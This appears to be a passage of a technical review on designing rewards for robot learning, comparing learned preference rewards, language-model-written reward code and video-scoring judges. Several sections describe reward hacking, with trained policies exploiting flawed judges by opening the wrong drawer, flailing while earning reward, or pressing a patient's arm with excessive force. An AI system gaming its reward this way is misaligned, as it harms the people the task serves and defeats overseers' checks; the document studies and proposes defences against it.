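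Learning a separate reward for each user takes more data than most people will provide, and each policy may need its own safety checks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, point out that American regulators require such checks for medical exoskeletons. Their method sorts users into a fixed number of groups. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their "good" and "bad" labels, refits each model mainly to its own group, and repeats. When labels were few and noisy, the groups' policies served users better overall than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. But the users were simulated, and real people may not fall into a few neat groups.

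Groups don't help when two people share one robot. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a method that weighs users' arguments for their preferences and selects one preference. At the shared desk, the robot would take path B or path C. Either choice gives one person their favourite path but is much worse for the other than path A would be. Their feedback about the paths can't determine which outcome is fairer.

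## Learned rewards and reward code compared

Preference learning relies on people's answers, which can be inconsistent, while a language model working alone writes reward code without any input from the people who will use the robot. The table compares these two sources of reward with general models such as *Robometer*, which are trained once on data from many robots and can then score video of new tasks.

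| | Learned from people's comparisons | Code written by a language model | General model that scores video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | From a handful to thousands per task | None for the code itself | None for a new task |
| Simulator state | Optional | Needed, or an estimate of it | Not needed |
| Task score | Not needed | Needed for a search like Eureka's | Not needed |
| Main cost | People's time | Training a policy for each candidate | Training the model once, then running it |
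| Can a person read it? | Only if it is a weighted sum of named features | Yes, though mistakes can be hard to spot | No, though some models write out reasons |
| Use on a real robot from cameras | Possible if it learned from images | Only with separate software to locate objects | Yes |
| Typical failure | Relies on something that merely accompanied good behaviour | Leaves out something the person cares about | Misses how the robot did the task |

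Zhang and colleagues point out that reward code moves much of the difficulty from scoring behaviour to deciding what to measure and measuring it reliably. A program can calculate exactly what its author intended and still reward the wrong behaviour. A network trained on comparisons can instead learn the wrong feature. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, such a network mostly learned the colour of a cube when only the size mattered.

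These methods differ in how behaviour is judged and in the form of the reward. Preference learning usually trains a neural network on human judgements, while Eureka writes the reward as a program and uses a task score to evaluate the resulting behaviour. RL-VLM-F also trains a network, but on a vision-language model's choices. Two newer methods, REvolve and ROSETTA, use people's judgements to produce reward programs.

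### Comparing the costs

Eureka's full search may train 400 policies for one task, while in Freeform Preference Learning, people compared 295 pairs of attempts at the toast task. These figures measure different things, and neither includes all the computation and human work its method requires.

The computing time for 400 training runs depends mostly on the simulator. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) needed 16 data-centre graphics processors for about 24 hours to train 16 policies for a simulated humanoid. At that rate, 400 policies would take 9,600 processor-hours. Eureka used a much faster simulator, so it probably needed far fewer. These figures exclude the calls to the language model and the human work of building the simulator and writing the task score.

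The search for good reward code may have to be repeated. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had a language model invent both the reward and the task score. The average candidate failed, so finding a good one took several runs. Some methods need less training. CARD, for example, refines reward code using feedback on trajectories, without training a policy in every round (*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

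The count of 295 comparisons excludes most of the work with the robot. People had to demonstrate the task, and the robot had to make the attempts that people later compared. The number of pairs doesn't show how many attempts this took, since 25 attempts can form 300 pairs. People gave about five labels per pair. If each pair took a minute, labelling would have taken about five hours, and the researchers still had to train a large reward model and a policy.

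Whether labelling or simulation is the greater burden depends on the user's resources. A laboratory with a fast simulator may find 400 training runs easier than five hours of labelling. Someone teaching a robot at home probably has no simulator of their kitchen, so they can't run Eureka's search.

### Correcting a written reward with comparisons

The most direct evidence comes from *Residual Reward Models*, which starts with an existing reward, called the *prior*, and uses comparisons to learn a correction:

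R = R₀ + r(state, action, R₀)

R₀ is the prior, and r is a neural network whose output stays between −1 and 1 at each step. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the total, R, and never changes the prior.

In the cup example, suppose the prior only subtracts 1 for every second of travel, so paths B and D have the highest reward, −3. If the correction learned from comparisons subtracts 2 for every second near the laptop, path A has the highest total, −5. People's answers don't have to teach the robot that time matters, because the prior already accounts for travel time.

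The researchers compared three priors. The first was handwritten, and for robot-arm tasks it penalised the distance from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal. For the second, GPT-5 read the environment's source code and wrote five rewards, and the researchers kept the one that performed best, without revising it. They learned the third from 50 demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. A simulated rater answered the same number of questions for every method.

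On four simulated arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, all three priors led to better results than PEBBLE, which learned from comparisons alone. GPT-5's prior led to the fastest learning and the highest success rate. But on a four-legged walking task, it led to slower learning than a handwritten prior that only rewarded staying upright.

The code GPT-5 wrote for a similar task, a two-legged walker, suggests why:

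R₀ = speed score + 0.5 × posture score + 0.5 × height score

GPT-5's reward adds a height score and a speed score, each with a maximum of 1, so a robot that stands still at the right height earns half the maximum. The benchmark's own reward multiplies a standing score by a movement score, and standing still earns only a sixth of the maximum. GPT-5's speed score is also almost flat at low speeds. At 0.1 metres per second, against a target of 1, the score is only 0.0015, so a robot gains practically nothing from its first slow steps. GPT-5 chose sensible quantities but combined them badly, so the comparisons had to cancel part of the prior before the robot could learn to walk.

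A reasonable prior also made learning much less sensitive to wrong answers. These are success rates for pressing a button:

| Simulated rater | Comparisons alone | With handwritten prior | With GPT-5's prior | With prior from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the Bradley–Terry model | 72% | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 16% | 99% | 91% | 47% |
| Wrong 15% of the time | 2% | 46% | 49% | 29% |

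The first row uses PEBBLE and the others use a different preference-learning method, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Priors also reduced the number of answers needed. With a tenth as many answers on this task, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, but it stayed at 85% or higher with the handwritten and GPT-5 priors.

The priors did poorly without corrections learned from the comparisons. On two arm tasks, policies trained only on handwritten priors succeeded at most 60% of the time, compared with 100% after correction. When the robot had only camera images, the handwritten and GPT-5 priors couldn't use the object's current position, and policies trained on them alone hardly ever succeeded. Policies trained on the corrected priors solved both image-based tasks.

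The researchers also reversed the sign of a handwritten prior, so that it rewarded moving away from the goal. The robot still learned to press the button every time, because the correction network receives the prior's value and can learn to reverse it. On a second task, learning was slower with the reversed prior than with no prior.

These results support using reward code as a starting point and comparisons to correct it. But nearly all the answers came from a program that knew the reference reward, so they couldn't reflect any preferences the benchmark's designers had left out. In the one experiment with human answers, five volunteers answered 400 questions about opening a window, and a simple handwritten prior again sped up learning. That experiment didn't include GPT-5's prior.

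### Letting people choose between reward programs

In REvolve, people's votes replace the task score in a search like Eureka's. Hazra and colleagues argue that Eureka's need for a task score is circular for subjective tasks such as driving well, because someone who could write a good score could probably write a good reward too. Their search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, and reinforcement learning trains a policy with each.
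2. Ten people each watch 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better driving or movement. They also tick boxes for what was satisfactory and what needs work.
3. An Elo rating, as in chess, turns the votes into a score for each program.
4. GPT-4 writes 16 new programs. About half change one component of an earlier program, and the rest combine components from two earlier programs. Better-rated programs are more likely to be used, and GPT-4 also sees people's comments on them.
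5. The search keeps a new program if its rating is at least the average of the group it joins. There are 13 such groups, which keeps different approaches alive for longer.

The search runs for seven generations. Every program starts with a rating of 1500, and each vote changes the ratings by

change = 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is a logistic function of the difference in ratings, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If two new programs meet, the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. If the loser then wins a rematch, it gains 17.5 points, because its expected result was slightly below 0.5.

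REvolve therefore fits much the same model of choice as ordinary preference learning, but it estimates one number per program instead of a reward for every state. Finding the best of 16 programs takes only four bits of information in principle, far less than fitting a neural network. However, voters can only choose among the programs GPT-4 has written. If none of them measures the distance to the laptop, voting can't add it, though a comment might lead GPT-4 to include it in the next generation.

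New judges then compared the final policies on three simulated tasks:

| Source of the reward | Driving | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve with human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with a task score | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with a task score | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

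Human feedback improved the rating of both methods on every task. REvolve gained about 70 points from it on the humanoid and door tasks, a lead that corresponds to winning 60% of votes. Human feedback also raised results on the handwritten task scores, so the improved ratings weren't simply due to the judges sharing the earlier voters' taste. It may have helped mainly because it was more detailed than the automatic score, which on the humanoid task measured only forward speed and whether the robot stayed up. Hazra and colleagues ran each search only twice, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

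Hazra and colleagues also reused the driving reward to train new policies in two unfamiliar settings. In one with similar traffic, REvolve's policy drove for 1,146 of 1,500 steps on average, compared with 759 for Eureka's and 710 for the experts'. In heavier traffic, all three policies usually failed within about 135 of 1,000 steps. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy's vision sometimes missed oncoming cars, which a better reward wouldn't fix.

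REvolve used 1,400 human comparisons per task. Hazra and colleagues estimate that learning a reward model would take far more data, but they base this on a video-classification data set of 650,000 clips. For each simulated robotics task, Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 comparisons of much shorter clips, which took less than an hour to answer. Watching REvolve's 1,400 pairs takes about 14 hours, even if both videos in a pair play at once. The tasks were different, but these figures don't support the claim that voting on programs saves human effort.

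It is also unclear how much REvolve's search method contributes. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran REvolve and Eureka with the same language model and a task score in place of human feedback. REvolve had the higher average score across six tasks, on a scale where 1 matches a human-designed reward. Most of its lead came from one cabinet-opening task on which the human-designed reward worked badly. On the other five, the reported scores average 1.19 for REvolve and 1.13 for Eureka.

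### Turning remarks into reward code

REvolve uses feedback from many people on one fixed task, whereas *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets one person change the task as they go, in their own words. Someone watching a robot push a ball might ask for it to start further back, then write, "no, get it to the center." The second remark doesn't name the ball or the target, and the person still wants the earlier change.

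ROSETTA deals with such remarks in several steps:

1. GPT-4o looks at images and measurements from the robot's last attempt, along with the earlier remarks. It rewrites the new remark as a full instruction, here to push the ball to the centre of the target while still starting further back.
2. GPT-4o divides the task into stages and describes what the reward should encourage in each.
3. Another language model, o1-mini, turns the plan into reward code. Follow-up questions make it check for common faults, such as a reward that is too sparse, rewards for later stages that apply too early, or positions that ignore an object's size. These checks produce several versions of the code, and the model corrects any errors that stop them running.
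4. Reinforcement learning trains policies with up to three versions, and the person picks the video they like best.

The person can then make another remark about that policy. Because the code changes each time, the method needs no fixed task score.

The researchers hired people online to give 116 preferences in 35 sequences across five simulated environments. Policies succeeded 87% of the time on average. For 86% of the preferences, people were more satisfied with the new behaviour than with the old, and the average satisfaction score was 79%. Success fell from 95% after the first preference in a sequence to 78% after the fourth, but at both points people were more satisfied with the new behaviour about 90% of the time.

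Success here means meeting the condition that the language model wrote into the code, which may not be what the person wanted. One person asked for the ball to be pushed along the table instead of lifted. They chose a policy that pushed it gently but never reached the target, with a success rate of zero, over policies that succeeded by picking it up. Only 66% of the policies people chose had the highest success rate available. Sometimes the language model barely changed the code in response to an unusual remark, so the success rate was high but was for the old task.

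Rewriting the remark first helped with this problem, raising the satisfaction score from 68% to 80% for remarks that depended on earlier ones. ROSETTA also satisfied people more than Eureka and Text2Reward did, except when people wanted only a correction to the existing task. Each method had a single round, although Eureka and Text2Reward were designed to improve over several.

They also used a real arm to test four pairs of successive preferences about stacking cubes. The policies were trained in simulation, the only place the reward was needed, and succeeded 72.5% of the time after the first preference and 80% after the second. Software estimated the cubes' positions from a single camera. Reward code can therefore lead to useful real-world behaviour when the objects are simple enough to track.

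### Cheap judges and trustworthy judges

REvolve collects 200 human comparisons per generation. On the humanoid task, its 16 policies train for five million steps each, so every generation needs 80 million reward values. People can't supply that many, so their judgements have to be used to shape a reward function that computes the values automatically.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, describes this as a trade-off. A judge's *availability* depends on how few resources its verdicts take, how early they arrive and how often one can ask for them. Its *credibility* is how strongly a high score indicates that the robot did the task well. Across four kinds of judge, the survey finds that credibility falls as availability rises.

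| Judge | Example | Availability | What limits its credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Comparing two clips | Slow and expensive | Inconsistent or subjective answers |
| Rules | Eureka's reward code | Cheap once the state is known | Rules or measurements that don't fit the task |
| Learned models | Robometer | Cheap and frequent, for many tasks | Errors on unfamiliar robots or behaviour |
| The robot's own model | The policy's confidence in its next action | Almost free | Familiar behaviour can still fail |

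This ordering is a broad pattern rather than a measurement on a common scale, and reward code doesn't fit it neatly. In a simulator, a rule can be easy to compute and completely reliable about what it measures. On a real robot, the same rule depends on cameras and tracking software. Even in simulation, the rule covers only what someone wrote into it. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks with separate safety checks, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

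How reliable a judge must be also depends on how it is used. Occasional errors tend to average out when the judge ranks policies that were trained without it, but if it supplies the training reward, training will push the policy towards behaviours the judge scores too highly. A video model could therefore be good enough to replace the voters in REvolve but still too unreliable to train a policy directly. Wan and colleagues found that researchers have hardly measured how well learned judges of robot behaviour hold up when policies are optimised against them.

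### Comparing them at equal human effort

None of the studies discussed here compares a reward learned from human preferences with reward code when both take the same amount of human work. *Residual Reward Models* comes closest, but it equalises only the number of answers and leaves out the time spent writing a prior, recording demonstrations or giving the code access to object positions. The REvolve and ROSETTA experiments compare programs with other programs, and Chang and colleagues' tests include no reward learned from preferences.

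A fair test could give several groups of people an hour each to teach the same robot. One group would compare clips to train a neural network, another would vote on reward programs, and a third would make remarks for a language model to turn into code. The remarks could also be used to train a network, as in *From Words to Rewards* (Urcelay et al., 2026), which used language models to turn people's written feedback into labels for individual states. The resulting reward model needed fewer interactions than the baseline methods. Giving the same remarks to this method and to ROSETTA would help show whether they are more useful for training a network or for writing a program.

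The researchers would also have to decide how to count preparation time. An engineer might spend a week writing software that locates cups and laptops, but thousands of robots could then use it. An hour that one person spends answering questions may help only that person. Reward code could therefore seem to need more preparation per user than a learned reward for a single robot, but less for a product with many users, even if the policies were equally good.

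## Does a high reward mean the behaviour people wanted?

Whatever its source, a reward usually goes up during training. That doesn't show that the robot is behaving better, because the policy may be hacking the reward.

### Why training finds a reward's mistakes

Suppose a reward model for the cup task scores 99% of motions correctly, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 8. The other 1% hold the cup up to the camera so that it appears to have arrived. The model gives these motions 10, although their true value is 0. If the robot tries n motions and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps one of these wrongly scored motions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

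| Motions tried | Chance of keeping a mistake | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 99% | 10.0 | 0.1 |

Searching a little for high-scoring motions improves the robot's behaviour, but *over-optimisation* occurs when further searching keeps raising the score while the behaviour gets worse. Reinforcement learning changes a policy gradually instead of picking one motion from a list, but it also moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including states where the reward is wrong. A reward model that has learned a spurious feature is especially vulnerable because its errors consistently favour the same behaviour.

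### Six reward-code methods on equal terms

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents BIRD, the most thorough test of reward code so far. The paper rebuilds 14 published methods as settings of one program, so that small differences in the code would not affect the results. It then compares six methods, including Eureka, REvolve and the Reward Design Agent, on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, except with CARD, which trained four.

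The methods performed similarly. REvolve, which here used a benchmark's score instead of people's votes, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the Reward Design Agent did best on the humanoid tasks. Most other differences were within the margin of error. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than its training budget, a tenth of theirs, would suggest.

The researchers also switched 30 design choices on and off in three of the methods. Only four clearly helped:

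- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest under its own reward during training
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

Feedback on the separate components of a reward, which had seemed important in Eureka's own experiments, had no clear benefit here.

The researchers started from the Reward Design Agent and tried 24 combinations of choices on four tasks. The best combination, ERA-U, still ranks rewards with a vision-language model. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks them by the reference reward. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and they kept those places when the researchers excluded the tasks used in development.

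For four of the methods, the researchers also measured the EPIC distance between the best reward in each round and the benchmark's own reference reward. On the Meta-World arm tasks, this distance rose slightly over five rounds, even though the searches were finding rewards that trained better policies. The distance also had almost no correlation with how well the policies scored.

### What people saw in the high-scoring policies

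Two of the researchers then watched 257 clips of the trained robots. They rated whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. They didn't know which method had produced each clip. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With a rank correlation of 1, the clips would be in the same order whether ranked by rating or by score.

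| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (arm tasks) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated robots) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (caring for a patient) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

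The two low correlations probably have different causes. On HumanoidBench, people's ratings were lower than the benchmark scores because the reference reward is given for staying in the right posture and moving forward, and a robot can do both without walking. Nine of the 67 learned policies received more than 75% of the reference reward, yet all nine looked unnatural to the raters, and some flailed wildly. To check that the problem wasn't specific to reinforcement learning, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both received about as much reward as the learned policies.

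On Assistax, people's ratings of the robots were higher than the benchmark's. In the videos, people could see the robot's arm reach the patient, but often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right spot or how hard it was pressing. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward. At one point, though, it pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms, which the video alone would not have revealed.

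The ratings are limited evidence, because both raters had helped to design the study and knew its purpose. On the clips they both saw, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion (24 clips) but only 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips). The researchers also picked clips to cover a range of scores, so the sample doesn't show how common unnatural behaviour is. An odd gait isn't always unwanted either, since a warehouse operator may not care how a robot walks as long as it arrives and doesn't fall over. The force on the patient's arm is stronger evidence of a bad reward, because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

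### How often models misjudge an attempt

Learned judges make mistakes even before a policy has trained against them. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) used 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources to test how well 13 detectors based on vision-language models could judge whether an attempt had succeeded. It scored them by *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

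| Detector | All sources | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Detectors did well when they could tell success from failure by which object had moved, but scored close to chance when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. The five detectors built specifically to spot robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. FailBench didn't include the leading models of late 2026, which have judged robot video more accurately in other tests, so current models could probably score higher than 0.77.

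A judge with an accuracy of 0.77 can reward more failures than successes if the policy rarely succeeds. For example, if the judge correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and the policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the judge will reward about 8 of the successes and 21 of the 90 failures. Nearly three quarters of the rewarded attempts would then be failures.

Li and colleagues' survey found that learned judges accept failures more often than they reject successes. One judge passed 61 of 101 failed runs. Even an unchanged judge can become less reliable as a policy improves. In a simulated placing task described in the survey, a controller's success rate rose from 67% to 97% without any training against the judge. The judge then accepted half of the remaining failures in which the object hovered over the tray, up from 31% before the improvement. More of these objects now hung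 just below the tray's rim, where the judge could hardly tell them from objects that had been put down.

BIRD's own judge, Claude Opus 5, had a similar weakness. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, almost twice as much as people's ratings did.

### Success and failure rising together

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a learned reward can teach a robot to do the wrong thing even when the reward separates successes from failures and the policy succeeds more often after training. Engineers usually trust a reward that passes these two checks.

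Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It started with a policy that did so 17% of the time and opened the upper drawer instead 14% of the time. The researchers trained it with several rewards and tested each resulting policy on 512 attempts. These are the average changes in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
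|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| How far the middle drawer opened, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The same thing happened when a real arm ran the simulation-trained policies for 120 attempts per reward. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8% of attempts before training, 24% after training with Robometer and 10% after training with the simulator's measurement.

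Robometer's scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer but not which one, and its overall accuracy hid this. Given one success and one failure from the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, because most failures barely moved any drawer and were easy to recognise. This fell to 54% when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. When the researchers changed the instruction to "open the top drawer" and rescored the same videos, Robometer still gave higher scores to the attempts that had opened the middle one. Robometer's own tests had already shown that RoboReward tends to reward actions on the wrong object.

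A short calculation explains why both outcomes increased. If training balances reward against distance from the starting policy, the best possible policy is

new probability = old probability × exp(k × reward) / Z

where k is larger when reward counts for more, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer and about 0.18 for other failures. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome, the robot's behaviour would change like this:

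| k | Opens the middle drawer | Opens the upper drawer instead | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% | 19% |

Opening the wrong drawer can become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores above the average for the attempts it can replace. If it scores highest, strong optimisation can destroy the original skill. In one run with a more restricted kind of training, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

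### Using several reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and trust the reward less where their scores differ. A simple version subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their average. Suppose three models give scores of 9, 2 and 4 to holding the cup up to the camera, and 4, 4 and 5 to carrying it normally. The first motion has the higher average, 5.0 against 4.3, but after the subtraction it gets 1.4 and the normal one gets 3.8. This method is called *pessimism* because it treats an uncertain reward as too high.

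Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gave less weight to rewards where an ensemble of value estimates or a group of annotators disagreed. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds, and Singha also tested it on simulated hopping and walking robots. However, the annotators were programs, and the method assumes that rewards are most wrong where disagreement is greatest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that pessimism reduced reward hacking when a system picked the best of many answers from a language model.

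Pessimism can't correct a mistake that all the models share. Robometer and RoboReward both gave above-average scores to opening the wrong drawer, so a combination of the two would probably still reward it. Navasardyan and colleagues also found little benefit from combining judges. A majority vote of their three best detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. On contact-rich assembly, the majority vote scored only 0.55.

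### Labelling what the current policy does

People can also keep labelling new behaviour during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. The closest recent test on a modern robot policy is by Luo and colleagues, though a simulator supplied the labels instead of people. They trained a small classifier on 384 attempts at a drawer task. Policies from earlier stages of the project made three quarters of these attempts, and some of those policies had trained against learned rewards, so their attempts could give the classifier examples of the kinds of failure that such training produces.

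When training started from a second policy, Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. The classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points and did not significantly change wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score was no better than using the classifier alone, so the gain came from the labels.

At a minute per video, a person could label 384 attempts in under seven hours. That is practical for one important task, but a general reward model is meant to avoid this kind of work. The researchers also stopped updating the classifier before the final training runs. Training a policy against it for longer might produce new behaviour that it wrongly rewards, and people would then have to label more attempts.

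### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from one that already behaves acceptably. In the calculation above, a stronger penalty means a smaller k. Both kinds of drawer opening then grow more slowly, but they still grow together. Luo and colleagues saw this during training with Robometer from the second starting policy:

| Training rounds | Distance from starting policy | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
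|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

The distance is the average *KL divergence* per decision, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Policies trained with the classifier and Robometer together moved slightly further, 2.38 on average, but did not open the wrong drawer more often, so the behaviour the reward encouraged mattered more than the distance.

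Limiting drift can still prevent a policy from losing a skill altogether, but it may also hold back useful learning. In a small trial during BIRD's development, a penalty for departing from a demonstrated policy lowered the average success rate by 27 percentage points. Limiting drift in one stage of training may also fail to prevent reward hacking in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models kept closer to a reference policy during offline training can hack their reward more when they later learn online.

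### Giving the judge better evidence

A judge that sees only video can't measure a force of 3 kilonewtons, so BIRD recommends giving judges the quantities that decide success, such as contact force or speed. ERA-U's judge receives measurements from the simulator, but the researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the measurements helped. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but none of the detectors used them. Retesting the detectors with these recordings would show whether force data helps on contact-rich tasks.

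The evidence for improving the images is better. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash first find the part of the scene that would answer the question, then judge a cropped video. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points overall, and from 0.57 to 0.59 on assembly. The system can also take a more active role and look for evidence itself. Li and colleagues describe a study of simulated flying robots in which a coding agent could write a short program to move the camera or prod an object when it wasn't sure an attempt had worked. It wrongly declared success in 5 of 60 trials, compared with 25 when it received only feedback on the final outcome.

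Luo and colleagues changed the images in another way: after each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the video again and gave it to Robometer. If the robot had opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new video showed that drawer still closed. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and hardly changed the number of wrong-drawer failures. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 11% of attempts, less than half as often as policies trained with the ordinary Robometer reward.

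This method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator during training and can hide damage. If the robot knocked the laptop off the desk while delivering the cup, the new video would show the laptop back in place. The researchers also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved. That failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

### Hard limits on what the robot may do

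Engineers can also forbid some behaviour regardless of its reward. A controller that stops the arm above a safe force would have prevented the scratching policy from pressing with 3 kilonewtons. Li and colleagues note that small, stable requirements such as speed limits and workspace boundaries are the easiest to specify and enforce, provided the robot's sensors are accurate enough. One system they describe translates safety rules into formal logic and checks a robot's plans against them. When attackers tried to make the robot follow dangerous plans, it carried out fewer than 3% of them, compared with over 92% without the checks.

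Such checks can be no more reliable than their rules. When GPT-4o turned plain descriptions into formal planning problems in one test, 94% of the problems were solvable but only 25% matched the description. Strict limits can also stop a robot from finishing its task.

Singha points out that a robot can obey every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. For example, opening the wrong drawer breaks no force or speed limit, and no reasonable safety rule would forbid it. Hard limits are therefore most useful against known dangers that a sensor can measure, and the rest of the task still depends on the reward.

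### Having people check the results

During BIRD's human study, people noticed that the vision-language model had been scoring clips where the camera didn't capture the outcome. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. An automatic search would have kept optimising despite both faults.

People are not perfect judges either. In one study cited by Li and colleagues, three people reviewed the same 30 computer-generated tasks and approved 80%, 63% and 41% of them. Reviewing only the judgements that people feel least sure about may not help. In BIRD, low-confidence ratings were slightly closer to the benchmark score than medium-confidence ones, although the difference could be due to chance.

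Reviewing a robot's attempts can be more useful before training than after it. Luo and colleagues suggest running the starting policy a few hundred times, sorting the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and comparing their average rewards. If the wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace, training is likely to make them more common. The check was right in all nine of the researchers' main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one block-stacking setup, they predicted that training with Robometer would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run, so a person could sort them by hand on a real robot, but would have to know which kind of failure to look for.

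To catch problems during training, Wan and colleagues propose having a panel of other judges check the attempts that the training judge accepts. The panel should reject attempts from a policy that has only learned to satisfy its own judge. This requires judges with different weaknesses. For example, RoboReward would be a poor check on a drawer policy trained with Robometer, because both reward opening the wrong drawer.
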